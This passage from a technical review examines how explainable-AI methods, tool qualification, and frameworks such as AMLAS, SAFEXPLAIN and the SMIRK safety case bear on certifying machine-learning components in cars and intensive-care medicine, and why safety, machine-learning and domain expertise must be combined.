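Simulators raise a similar problem, and TR 5469 sets out how engineers can gain confidence in them. Engineers assess whether the simulator suits its purpose, whether it can reveal faults, whether its data and algorithms are correct, and whether its results match reality. To check the match with reality, they can drive a real vehicle through a scenario they have simulated and compare the results. They cannot check an explanation of a network this way, because it has no physical counterpart to measure.

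The team could avoid qualification by changing the wiper signal in each of the 5,000 situations and comparing the network's outputs. This would expose a false result from the library and find the ten situations hidden in the average. An engineer would have to judge the unrealistic combinations, such as heavy rain with the wipers off, and untested situations would remain. The team could still reasonably argue for TD1, which would lower the library to TCL1. However, the safety evidence would then come from the direct test, and the SHAP values would only have helped the team decide which signal to examine.

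IEC 61508 would be more lenient about the library itself, treating it as a T2 tool. The developer would have to document its behaviour and assess how much the project relies on it. DO-330 would probably place it at TQL-5, the least strict level, or at TQL-4 if the developers of highly critical software used it to replace other checks. Neither classification makes the evidence more persuasive. Even if the library were well documented, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not include post hoc explanation in its tables of software techniques.

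PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools that support its safety lifecycle, so a car maker can at least argue for confidence in a tool under a recognised clause. The argument still has to connect the tool's output with a safety requirement.

### Interviews with certification experts

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 about using XAI to develop and certify AI. All of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The team rated each expert's knowledge of certification and of XAI from 0 to 4. Six had the top rating for certification and five had it for XAI, but only one had it for both.

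Opinion was divided on XAI's role in certification. One group expected it to have little influence. Some thought other measures, such as performance thresholds, would matter more, while others thought explanations of complex systems could not be robust and comprehensive enough, or would become too intricate to use. The other group, which included many who had used XAI successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that XAI finds defects, so it belongs in the process even without a numerical measure. They regarded it as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and considered human inspectors still essential.

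The interview summaries record how much impact each person expected XAI to have on certification. Sorting them by expertise shows a difference.

| Expected impact | Active XAI researchers | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 3 |
| Low to medium | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Medium to high | 1 | 0 |

The researchers may know more about what the methods can do, or they may overrate their own field. Fifteen people are too few to tell which. The most optimistic expert pointed to the theoretical guarantees of methods such as integrated gradients. This is weak support, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with such guarantees can still mislead.

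The supporters are right about debugging, but the sceptics have the stronger case about certification. If a heat map suggests that a model relies on a hospital's watermark, an engineer can remove the watermark and see whether the output changes. The engineer learns much less from a heat map that looks sensible, because the method may have missed a fault or the fault may appear only in other images. Assessors mostly have to rely on this second kind of result, because they need evidence that the model has no defects.

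The experts' own projects fit this pattern. One expert had found errors in an image application and another had found bias in a text application. Failures often happened because the audience could not understand the explanations, specialists had no time to study them, or nobody had the expertise to check the correlations. Two experts reported trouble with time series, and in one case the methods could not detect features that depended on frequency. This is a significant weakness for safety work because engines, brakes and patient monitors all produce time series.

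Almost all the experts agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, now or in the future, or that measuring it will at least require user studies. User studies can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether the explanation is true. The experts also called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, so that companies would know how to comply. It is hard to see how standards bodies could supply a metric for something that most of these experts consider unmeasurable.

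Two of the experts doubted that such bodies should try. They considered explainability more a social question than a technical one, and one added that committee members may lack the time to keep up with XAI research. They have a point about how much explanation a patient or the public deserves, but whether an explanation matches what a network computed is a technical question that public debate could not answer.

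Fresz and colleagues recruited the experts through their own networks. They argue that the main opinions had converged, so more interviews with similarly informed people would add nothing. This seems too confident for a sample from one region. A later version of *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* adds recommendations for policy makers, researchers and developers, and keeps the conclusion that XAI helps in development but is likely to have limited impact on certification.

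### Evidence that conforms but is wrong

Two interviewees, both with the highest rating for certification, described a problem that better explanation methods might not solve. Assessors check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard. They have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct, and they assume that it matches the product and how the manufacturer developed it. For any product, this assumption can be false because the manufacturer lied, but with XAI it can also be false when the manufacturer is honest, because the method may produce a false explanation that nobody recognises as false.

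In the braking example, the assessor might receive a signed report with 5,000 Shapley values, an average below the limit and the software version. The report could conform to the project's plan even if the network still depended on the wipers.

The two experts somewhat overstate the gap in existing practice, since tool qualification exists to give confidence in the evidence that tools produce. But qualification compares a tool with a specification of what it should do. The specification for a coverage tool is simple, and anyone can check an example by hand, whereas the important requirement for an explanation tool would be that its explanations are faithful, and there is no agreed test for that.

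Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, but current methods hardly allow this. Otherwise, assessors would have to examine how the manufacturer generated each explanation, which would require detailed knowledge of AI and XAI. Assessors would probably learn more by requesting the underlying model and having a few claims tested directly than by requesting a longer report.

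Another interviewee identified two assumptions behind conventional testing that neural networks break. One of them, the uniformity hypothesis, is that one test can represent a class of similar inputs. If the valve controller opens at 2.7 bar, an engineer can reasonably expect it to open at 2.8 bar. But a detector that recognises one pedestrian may miss another at the same distance in a different coat, and nobody can say in advance which pedestrians are similar enough for one test to represent them all.

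The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a competent programmer's software fails in at least partly predictable ways. For example, a programmer might write "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", so testers know to check values around the limit. Nobody explicitly programmed a neural network's decisions, so testers have no comparable list of likely mistakes, and the errors can appear random.

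TR 5469 has an annex that describes testing by classes of similar inputs as applicable to AI, but the annex deals with Class I elements, which existing standards already cover, so it does not conflict with the interviewee's objection. For models trained on data, the report includes a check on whether results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group. Testing uniformity instead of assuming it is a sensible response to the objection. The interviewee also recommended that developers document their assumptions about AI and XAI, which they often fail to do even for conventional software.

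### Certificates issued so far

Assessors have begun to issue certificates for AI in cars without waiting for a measure of explainability. On 27 August 2026, the German testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under PAS 8800. The certificate covers the management processes of the product development and research centre at Dongfeng Motor, a Chinese state-owned car maker. TÜV Rheinland says the evidence for such assessments consists of documentation and results from datasets, models, testing and monitoring in operation.

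The certificate shows that an assessor can apply PAS 8800 to an organisation. It does not establish that any particular network is safe, and the announcement does not mention explanations. TÜV Rheinland sells these audits, so its statement that the specification closes an important gap is not neutral.

TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) has gone further and developed its own audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz and other partners. The catalogue translates technical, legal and ethical requirements into criteria an auditor can verify. Its three main parts are secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. A catalogue like this can make one company's audits consistent, but other assessors are not obliged to use it.

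### SAFEXPLAIN

Several groups have tried to build explanation into functional safety from the start. In an early proposal, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) organised five safety concepts and compared their cost and difficulty. They also discussed a development process based on explainable AI and Automotive SPICE, a framework for assessing how car suppliers develop software.

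SAFEXPLAIN, a European Union project from October 2022 to September 2025, was a much larger attempt. Its partners included the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the Swedish research institute RISE, the space software company AIKO and the functional safety company exida Development. According to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the aim was to create explainable deep learning that engineers could trace from end to end and that met functional safety requirements without losing performance. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, an announcement for one of the project's webinars, said that machine-learning development lacked systematic ways to integrate XAI.

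CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* describes the project's first 18 months. By then, the project partners had defined a safety lifecycle that covers data selection, training and the operation of the trained network. They had also designed architectures for three degrees of reliance on AI. In the least demanding, the network provides extra safety-related information. In the next, it intervenes in managing safety, and in the most demanding, it carries out the safety function itself.

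The explanation part consisted largely of checks on whether to trust a prediction. One check looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only to identify people. Another estimates whether the model can predict reliably even when the input is familiar. A third looks for inputs with too little information, for example because one object covers another. The team also built the supporting software and adapted its automotive, railway and space examples to run on NVIDIA's Orin, a specialised processor.

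These checks signal when a system or an operator should be careful, but reveal much less about why the network reached its decision. They fit into a safety case more easily because their warnings can be tested against known answers. A team can run a check on 1,000 scenes with unfamiliar objects, count how many it flags and set a limit on the misses, and an assessor can repeat the test. A heat map or a set of Shapley values has no known right answer to compare it with.

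By July 2025, the project had a small demonstrator that combined explainability in the design with monitoring during operation (insideHPC, *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project*, 2025). In the demonstrator, the AI influences decisions but does not determine them alone. This was a prudent choice, but the hardest case, a network that carries out the safety function itself, lacks a comparable demonstration.

According to AIKO, the project also produced guidelines, libraries and software tools that others can use, and the partners tried them in the three case studies. As the project ended, exida Development's *SAFEXPLAIN* (2025) published a catalogue of scenarios for cars, trains and spacecraft, with the conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour in each.

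There is little evidence of acceptance. In their interim report, the partners wrote that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the safety lifecycle positively, but they did not name these entities or describe the assessment. The partners were also in contact with standards bodies and gave them examples. There appears to be no published verdict on the finished system from a named, independent assessor. A partner such as exida Development could not provide one, whatever its expertise in functional safety, because it is not independent.

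## Why machine-learning and safety knowledge must be combined

An assessor follows a safety case from a hazard to a safety requirement, then to a numerical target for the model, then to a test or explanation that shows whether the model meets the target, and finally to a claim that the system is safe enough. People with different training work on these steps, and someone working on one step can misinterpret a correct result from the step before.

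*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York process that divides this work into six stages. The team decides what the component must do to keep the system safe, turns this into requirements for the model, collects the data, trains the model, verifies it on data its developers have not used, and checks it again in the finished system. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety case, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

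### From a missed stop sign to a safety claim

The running example in AMLAS is a car that must recognise stop signs, so the domain expert is someone who knows roads and vehicles. In a hospital, the domain expert would be a clinician.

| Link | Safety engineer knows | Machine-learning engineer knows | Domain expert knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How an error could lead to harm | Which errors detectors tend to make | What happens at real junctions |
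| Safety requirement | How much risk the component may carry | What accuracy is achievable | Speeds, braking distances and road layouts |
| Model metric | Which errors matter most | What the metric rewards and hides | Which conditions it must cover |
| Test or explanation | Whether the evidence fits the requirement | Whether the data and method are sound | Whether the cases are realistic |
| Claim | Whether the argument holds together | Whether the installed model matches the tested one | Whether the assumptions match actual use |

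The hazard analysis identifies two dangers. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed, and a car that detects a sign where there is none may stop suddenly and be hit from behind. A machine-learning engineer working alone might give both errors equal weight.

A system can create a hazard even when its classification is correct. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose use revealed a hazard that its designers had not foreseen. The classification was correct, but the accompanying tissue map had too little marked on it. That case would count as a success in an accuracy score, and only someone who knows how doctors use the map would see the danger.

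To write the safety requirement, the engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. They then account for how many signs the car will encounter and how many camera frames it will capture of each. In the example, the resulting requirements are that the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

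The 80-metre requirement depends on the car's speed and brakes. If the car reacts after one second and then slows at 5 m/s², it needs about 72 metres to stop from 80 km/h but 105 metres from 100 km/h. Without a vehicle engineer, the team could build a detector that meets its requirement but detects the sign too late for the car to stop.

The next step is to turn these requirements into a metric. Machine-learning engineers often judge detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. When there are several classes of object, engineers average this figure across the classes and call the result mAP. Paterson and colleagues set the threshold in their example at 0.90.

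Suppose a detector finds stop signs in 90% of the frames that contain one and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so its average precision is 0.90 and it passes the threshold. But it misses the sign in 10% of those frames, twice the 5% that the safety requirement allows. A safety engineer who doesn't know how average precision works would have no reason to question the 0.90, nor would a machine-learning engineer who hasn't seen the 95% requirement. AMLAS requires the team to justify the threshold by showing that the original safety requirements hold. This detector would fail that check, but someone has to understand both the metric and the safety requirement to carry it out.

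The third requirement is just as awkward to translate, because it is stated in metres on the road, while detectors measure position by how much two boxes overlap in the image.

The metric must also hold in bad conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. A domain expert has to say which are viable and which are missing from the list. The images in the example come from Germany, so someone who knows British signs has to remove those showing signs not found on British roads.

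Test results need the same kind of interpretation. In the example, the engineers use a verification tool to find how much simulated fog the detector can tolerate, and get a "perturbation level" of 0.5. They can't use this number to judge safety until someone who knows the camera and the local weather relates it to real fog.

The final claim concerns the model in the car, which may differ from the one in the laboratory. Software for small on-board computers often stores a network's weights with fewer digits, which can make the network less accurate. A safety engineer who doesn't know this could use good test results from the laboratory model as evidence for the model in the car, which nobody has tested. Under AMLAS, the team therefore repeats the verification on the vehicle's own hardware.

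### Five missed frames

A correct metric can leave out a lot that matters for safety. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car fails to brake in time only if the detector misses the same person in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of braking too late is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one pedestrian in 100,000. If the misses all come from pedestrians the detector never recognizes, perhaps because they wear dark coats, the probability is 10%.

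| Where the misses come from | Frames missed | Pedestrians missed in all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, independently in each frame | 10% | 0.001% |
| One pedestrian in twenty is never seen, and the other misses are independent | 10% | 5% |
| One pedestrian in ten is never seen, and the others always are | 10% | 10% |

The middle row is probably closest to real detectors. Nearly all the danger in that row comes from the 5% of pedestrians who are hard to see, rather than from random misses.

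A machine-learning engineer would correctly report 90% recall for all three detectors. A safety engineer used to random hardware failures might multiply the probabilities of a miss in each frame and conclude that five frames give ample protection. They would catch this mistake only if one of them knew that the braking decision uses several frames and the other knew that errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. They could then count misses per pedestrian and look at what the missed pedestrians have in common. Grouping the errors, as Fahmy and colleagues did with HUDD, would help them find those common features.

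Test results are weaker statistical evidence when the frames are related. Safety standards set no target failure probabilities for software because software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that such targets make sense for learned components. Some faults will certainly remain in these components, and engineers can estimate how often operation will trigger one.

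In one example, a stop-sign recogniser must have a probability of dangerous failure below 0.2%, and the team wants 99.99% confidence in the result. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149. This assumes that the labels are perfect and that the car never leaves the conditions it was designed for. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, and each wrong label may hide a dangerous failure, the recogniser must miss fewer than 64. If instead the car spends 0.05% of its time outside the intended conditions, the team has to assume that the recogniser always fails there, and the permitted failure rate in the test falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

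A machine-learning engineer can run the test but can't estimate from the test images how often drivers will cross the border or when the authorities will redesign a sign. Kläs and colleagues expect the team to use vehicle data and expert judgement for these estimates.

They also name correlation between test images as a threat but don't calculate its effect, which can be very large. If the 100,000 images show 5,000 signs in 20 frames each, and the recogniser either finds a sign in all 20 frames or misses it in all of them, the test contains only 5,000 independent results. A recogniser with a failure probability of 0.002 would miss no signs with probability 0.998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. It would miss at most one with probability 0.0005, which is above the 0.0001 that 99.99% confidence allows. The team can therefore accept no missed signs, whereas the original calculation allowed 148 missed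 images.

### Taking patients off a ventilator

The fullest attempt to carry explanations through such a chain comes from medicine. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built part of a safety case for a model that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Three of the four researchers are at York, and two of those also helped to write AMLAS. The fourth, Tom Lawton, is at Bradford Royal Infirmary.

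If extubation, the removal of the breathing tube, happens too early, doctors may have to put the tube back urgently. If it happens too late, the patient faces more discomfort and a continuing risk of complications such as pneumonia. The team's safety requirement was that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". This covers both dangers but doesn't limit how often the model may be early or late, so nobody could tell whether the model had met it.

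The team compared six kinds of model on MIMIC-III, a large collection of intensive-care records. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient from one group above a randomly chosen patient from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
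| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Simple neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

Logistic regression was the best of the models that a person can read directly, but it would rank about 17 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly, compared with 8 for the convolutional network. The team chose the convolutional network and accepted that they would have to explain it afterwards. The difference is large enough to make this reasonable, although AUC, the measure behind these figures, covers every possible decision threshold and a hospital would use only one. A clinician would also want to know how many patients the model would release too early at that threshold.

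The first use of explanation was to decide which patients to train the model on. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours. Medical studies suggest that removing the tube too early is one cause of such failures, so its removal doesn't prove that the patient was ready. An engineer without clinical advice might well have treated these cases as ordinary examples of readiness.

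The team trained one network with the patients whose extubation had failed and one without them. Overall accuracy changed only slightly. They picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed cases correctly predicted that the patient still needed the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. The team used influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training example, to list the 15 examples that had harmed the prediction for this patient most. Three were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed cases, more had harmed the prediction than had helped it, so the team left the failed cases out.

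This is a good use of an explanation, because the team started with a clinical suspicion and used the method to look for support. However, the support is weak, since it comes from one patient, whom the team chose because the networks disagreed. Comparing the two networks' dangerous errors across all the test patients would have given stronger evidence without needing an explanation method.

Next, the team used DeepLIFT to rank the 25 input features by their average importance across the dataset. The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode, the peak pressure when breathing in, and the pressure setting that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The clinicians consulted found the ranking sensible, and it broadly matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

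A clinician could also interpret the ranking less favourably. Doctors choose the ventilator's mode, and some modes don't allow the patient to breathe spontaneously. If doctors change the mode when they are already preparing to remove the tube, the network may have learned to detect their plans. It would then score well on past records but be of little use to a doctor who hasn't yet decided whether to remove the tube. The ranking isn't enough to establish whether this happened, but a clinician and a machine-learning engineer can use it to decide what to test.

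The team then used counterfactuals to examine the network's robustness for one patient, a 78-year-old woman. The network's output for her was 0.93, and an output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A program called DiCE generated three counterfactuals, which changed five, nine and five of her features and gave outputs of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36 respectively. Jia and colleagues concluded that the network was robust for this patient because at least five features had to change to reverse its recommendation, but added that they would need to examine many more patients.

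Even for this patient, the conclusion goes too far. The program found two ways of reversing the prediction with five changes, but it did not rule out doing so with four. A search for counterfactuals can show that a model is fragile, but showing that it isn't takes an exhaustive search or a formal proof. A machine-learning engineer should spot this. A clinician might notice that in the first alternative the patient breathes faster and has less oxygen in her arteries, neither of which looks like an improvement. All three alternatives also include a successful trial of breathing unaided, which may account for much of the change.

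Finally, the team arranged the evidence in a diagram that breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The last column of the table combines the gaps the team marked with those described above.

| Claim | Evidence | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | The whole argument |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | AUC comparison | Error rates at the threshold in use |
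| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence of the failed extubations | Reasons for other training choices |
| The software is technically correct | None in this study | The whole argument |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Other patients, and proof that smaller changes are harmless |
| Predictions rest on clinically relevant factors | DeepLIFT ranking, medical literature and clinicians' opinions | A test of whether the model follows doctors' plans |

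Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods have a valuable role in safety assurance but are not sufficient, and that their evidence would not justify using the model on patients. Clinical trials will often be necessary as well. They leave it to clinicians to judge whether the model's behaviour is right. That judgement was necessary in their study because the methods produced lists and rankings, each of which became evidence only when someone with medical knowledge compared it with what happens to patients.

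The value of such evidence also depends on which explanation a team produces and for whom. Ward and Habli proposed a template for this part of a safety case in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (2020). To claim that a model is interpretable enough, a team has to argue that it has chosen the right method, format and context (the time, setting and audience) for the explanation.

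For the ventilator model, the template would rule out giving everyone the same explanation. A ranking averaged over all patients may suit a regulator before approval, but a doctor at the bedside needs information about one patient that takes seconds to read. The clinician can say whether the format is usable, the machine-learning engineer whether the method suits the network, and the safety engineer which hazard the explanation is supposed to reduce. An explanation that doesn't reduce any hazard doesn't belong in the safety case. The template organises these claims but can't supply the evidence for them, so measuring faithfulness remains a problem.

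### SMIRK, a safety case without explanations

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator and whose models do not explain their outputs. The team followed AMLAS and believe they were the first people other than its creators to use it comprehensively.

A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A version of the YOLO detector with about 7.5 million parameters then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The safety case relies on requirements, controlled data and tests. The system is permitted to operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for such narrow conditions, the safety case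 needed 34 items of documentation and evidence.

The hazard analysis found that missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Accuracy figures alone would not suggest this difference. The team therefore set a strict limit of 0.1% on false detections per image and chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 for the detector to meet it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed pedestrians, so choosing it means deciding which people to put at risk, even though it looks like routine tuning.

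One SMIRK requirement limits consecutive misses. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. Another requirement allows a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres. At that rate, only 95.8% of sequences would satisfy the five-frame rule, even if misses were independent. To reach 99%, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% if misses were independent, and to 1% if the detector always missed a pedestrian in all five frames or in none. The five-frame rule is therefore much stricter, which is easy to overlook when the two requirements are listed together.

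A sensible rule about the second network's output can undo the protection that repeated frames provide. Once the network has rejected an object as unfamiliar, SMIRK ignores that object in all later frames. If the network wrongly rejected 1% of pedestrians in the first frame it examined, SMIRK would never brake for that 1%. Without the rule, the network could still accept them in a later frame. Borg and colleagues justify the rule by the fact that each scenario contains only one object. A machine-learning engineer who looked only at the network's error rate per frame would miss the rule's effect on braking.

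The meaning of "false positive" caused a similar difficulty. The team counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered. In two of their examples, the detector found a real pedestrian but drew a box of the wrong size, with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4. Both counted as false positives in the model test, although braking would have been the right action. A safety engineer would therefore be wrong to read the false-positive count as the number of times the car would brake unnecessarily.

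Combining people's knowledge also improved the requirements. Reviewers from several organisations formally inspected the documents, each reading from the point of view of their own expertise. After inspecting the system requirements, the team added two more, that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance. The team also required the data to include images without pedestrians, partly to anticipate questions from safety assessors. Detectors of this kind normally learn from the background of every image anyway, so this requirement was mostly for readers who might not know that.

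Two of the main lessons from Borg and colleagues are that project members need training in evaluating object detectors, because it is so unintuitive, and that the whole team must agree on the essential trade-offs in the formula for choosing the best model.

SMIRK shows that a team can write a full safety argument for an opaque model, but the narrow conditions made this much easier. The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures, and the team could generate 4,928 scenarios with them. Real streets vary far more than any set of scenarios can cover, so an explanation of why the detector misses someone would be more valuable there. The evaluation consisted of workshops and peer review, so it gives no evidence that an independent safety assessor would accept such an argument for a real car.

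### How much of this is specific to machine learning?

Safety engineers have always depended on other people's knowledge. The programmer of the valve controller can't tell from the code that the vessel bursts at 3 bar. The control-system incidents described earlier involved no machine learning, yet 44% of them began with the specification.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) take this argument further in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by researchers at TU Braunschweig and staff of MAN, Deutsche Bahn, Mercedes-Benz and Infineon. They think people blame AI for too much of the difficulty with automated driving. Much of that difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and it would remain even if programmers wrote every line of code by hand.

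One example is a car that passes a row of parked vehicles just as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. A hazard analysis identifies the dangerous behaviour as continuing in the lane too fast to stop. This happens because nobody specified hidden areas as places where a pedestrian might be. Hand-written software would have the same gap. Machine learning matters only at the next step, when the team turns the missing specification into a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

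The example is hypothetical, but it is convincing about where the analysis should begin. Nolte and colleagues say their approach still needs refinement and validation. The example also shows that Paterson and colleagues overstate their point when they write that established methods for assuring conventional software components are not applicable to learned ones. AMLAS itself starts from an ordinary hazard analysis, so the two groups disagree less than their wording suggests.

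Nolte and colleagues question how different AI is, but they accept that some problems are specific to it. Hand-written code has no real counterpart to labels, class balance or dataset coverage. Small changes in the input can greatly change a network's output, and engineers can't inspect its structure as they would other parts of a system. Nolte and colleagues also agree that safety and AI engineers must work closely together to connect a model's metrics with the safety of the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have finished the system-level analysis before the AI work starts, and it offers no specific method for joining the two.

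Machine learning changes how people can divide the work. For the valve, a process engineer can write "open within 2 seconds at 2.6 bar", a programmer can implement it, and a tester can check it. That sentence contains the safety knowledge they need, so none of them needs much of the others' training. No sentence specifies "recognise a pedestrian" or "recognise a patient who is ready" as completely. Part of the specification is in the examples and labels, and the people who prepare them make safety decisions. The ventilator team made one when they left out the failed extubations, and the SMIRK team made another when they set the threshold at 0.448.

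These decisions also recur when a model is retrained. A programmer who corrects one condition in the valve controller can usually say which behaviour will change, but a machine-learning engineer who retrains a detector to recognise wheelchairs may also alter its response to cyclists. A safety engineer has to know this to ask for the right tests again. A small decision tree with two thresholds requires much less of this combined knowledge, because a doctor can check the thresholds and a safety engineer can trace them to a requirement, much as with ordinary code.

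## Who must have the expertise, and what it costs

A project that needs both safety and machine-learning knowledge can hire one person trained in both fields, form a mixed team of specialists, or divide the work between separate teams that exchange agreed documents. Each arrangement tends to let different mistakes through.

The most detailed evidence on these arrangements comes from ordinary software projects. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations that build products containing machine learning. The researchers compared the interviews with 61 research papers and sent a draft to the interviewees, ten of whom replied and broadly agreed with it. Of the interviewees, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. The study has no category for safety engineers,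 so its findings apply to safety projects only by analogy. Safety projects usually keep stricter records than these companies did, but they also have to coordinate safety engineers with the other professions.

### One person trained in both fields

Someone who knows both machine learning and safety engineering can catch a mistake sooner than two specialists who must first discover that they misunderstood each other. For example, this person would see immediately that a stop-sign detector with an average precision of 0.90 may still miss too many signs to meet its safety requirement.

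Such people appear to be rare. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, warns that safety engineers and AI specialists have rarely had experience of each other's field. Only one of the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues had the top rating in both certification and XAI, though the sample was small.

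*The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to assist safety engineers, divides safety competence into five separate dimensions, including knowledge of standards and approval procedures. It argues that no single professional is strongest in all five. If safety engineering alone is too broad for one person to master, adding machine learning makes the job harder.

People may also know their second field less well than their job title suggests. One interviewee in Nahar and colleagues' study described machine-learning engineers who were really software engineers. They copied code and did not understand overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A safety engineer with a week's training in XAI could produce a correct chart of Shapley values and draw the wrong conclusion from it. If this engineer is the project's only expert,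 no colleague can challenge the conclusion, and the project loses its expertise when the engineer leaves.

Nahar and colleagues recommend "T-shaped" professionals, who know one field deeply and others broadly. A T-shaped safety engineer would know to ask whether the test images are independent, or how the software filled in missing features when it calculated a Shapley value, but would leave the answers to a specialist. Training engineers to this level is more realistic than training them to master both fields.

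### A mixed team

A team can know more than any of its members, and they can question each other before a mistake reaches the design. The IET suggests including a data scientist in the hazard analysis. Safety engineers often use guidewords such as "none", "too late" and "opposite" to imagine how a function could fail. For a pedestrian detector, "too late" might mean detecting someone when the car can no longer stop. A data scientist can add failures that the guidewords may not suggest, such as distribution shift, where road conditions drift away from those in the training data.

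Putting people in the same team does not guarantee that they work together. One organisation in the interview study had a single eight-person team building a health product, and its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. Nahar and colleagues found data scientists working in isolation in every type of organisation they studied. In one company, the data scientists and product developers discovered only late in the project that they had made different assumptions about the model's inputs.

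Some team members also take part in only some stages of a project. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) cites a survey in which data scientists took part in every step of data science projects, while software engineers were more involved in core technical activities. A safety engineer with a similarly limited role could miss decisions that affect safety, such as the ventilator team's choice to leave failed extubations out of the training data.

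Even people who talk every day may use the same word differently. In the interviews, data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers took it to mean response time. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) compares the two fields' testing vocabularies. The table shows the differences that matter most for safety.

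| Term | In conventional software testing | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A precise behaviour that the program must show | Often a probability, such as detecting 91% of stop signs |
| Test case | An input and expected result, designed for a particular purpose | A labelled example, usually from a representative sample |
| End of testing | Often when the tests reach a required coverage | Usually when the model has processed every example in the test set |
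| Test report | Lists the failed tests and the coverage | Usually gives an overall score, such as accuracy |
| Response to failure | Find the fault and fix it | Train a new model and collect new test data |

If a machine-learning engineer reports that testing is complete, a safety engineer may assume the tests covered every relevant condition. The machine-learning engineer may only mean that the model has processed the whole test set, which might not contain any snow-covered signs.

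Jöckel and colleagues also distinguish testing, which produces quantitative evidence that a model meets its requirements, from analysis, which looks for weak points that developers can improve. They place explanation methods under analysis. A team that calls both activities "testing" could easily present a heat map as a test result.

The comparison is useful, but it rests on the researchers' experience in the two fields. They did not measure how often these differences cause errors, or whether a shared vocabulary prevents those errors.

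### Separate teams joined by documents

Separate teams let a company buy a model from a supplier and still keep a record that an assessor can follow. The arrangement is also familiar. In 18 of the 28 organisations, the people who developed the model also deployed it, and most of them gave the product team an interface that the product could use to request predictions.

This works only if the documents contain what the other team needs, and in the interviews they often did not. Developers usually received an accuracy target and sometimes rules on data security, but almost never a requirement for explainability. One participant had to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Another gave several labelling companies the same unclear specification and got widely different labels. In a safety project, inconsistent labels for partly hidden pedestrians would change what the detector learns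 and what counts as a miss in its tests.

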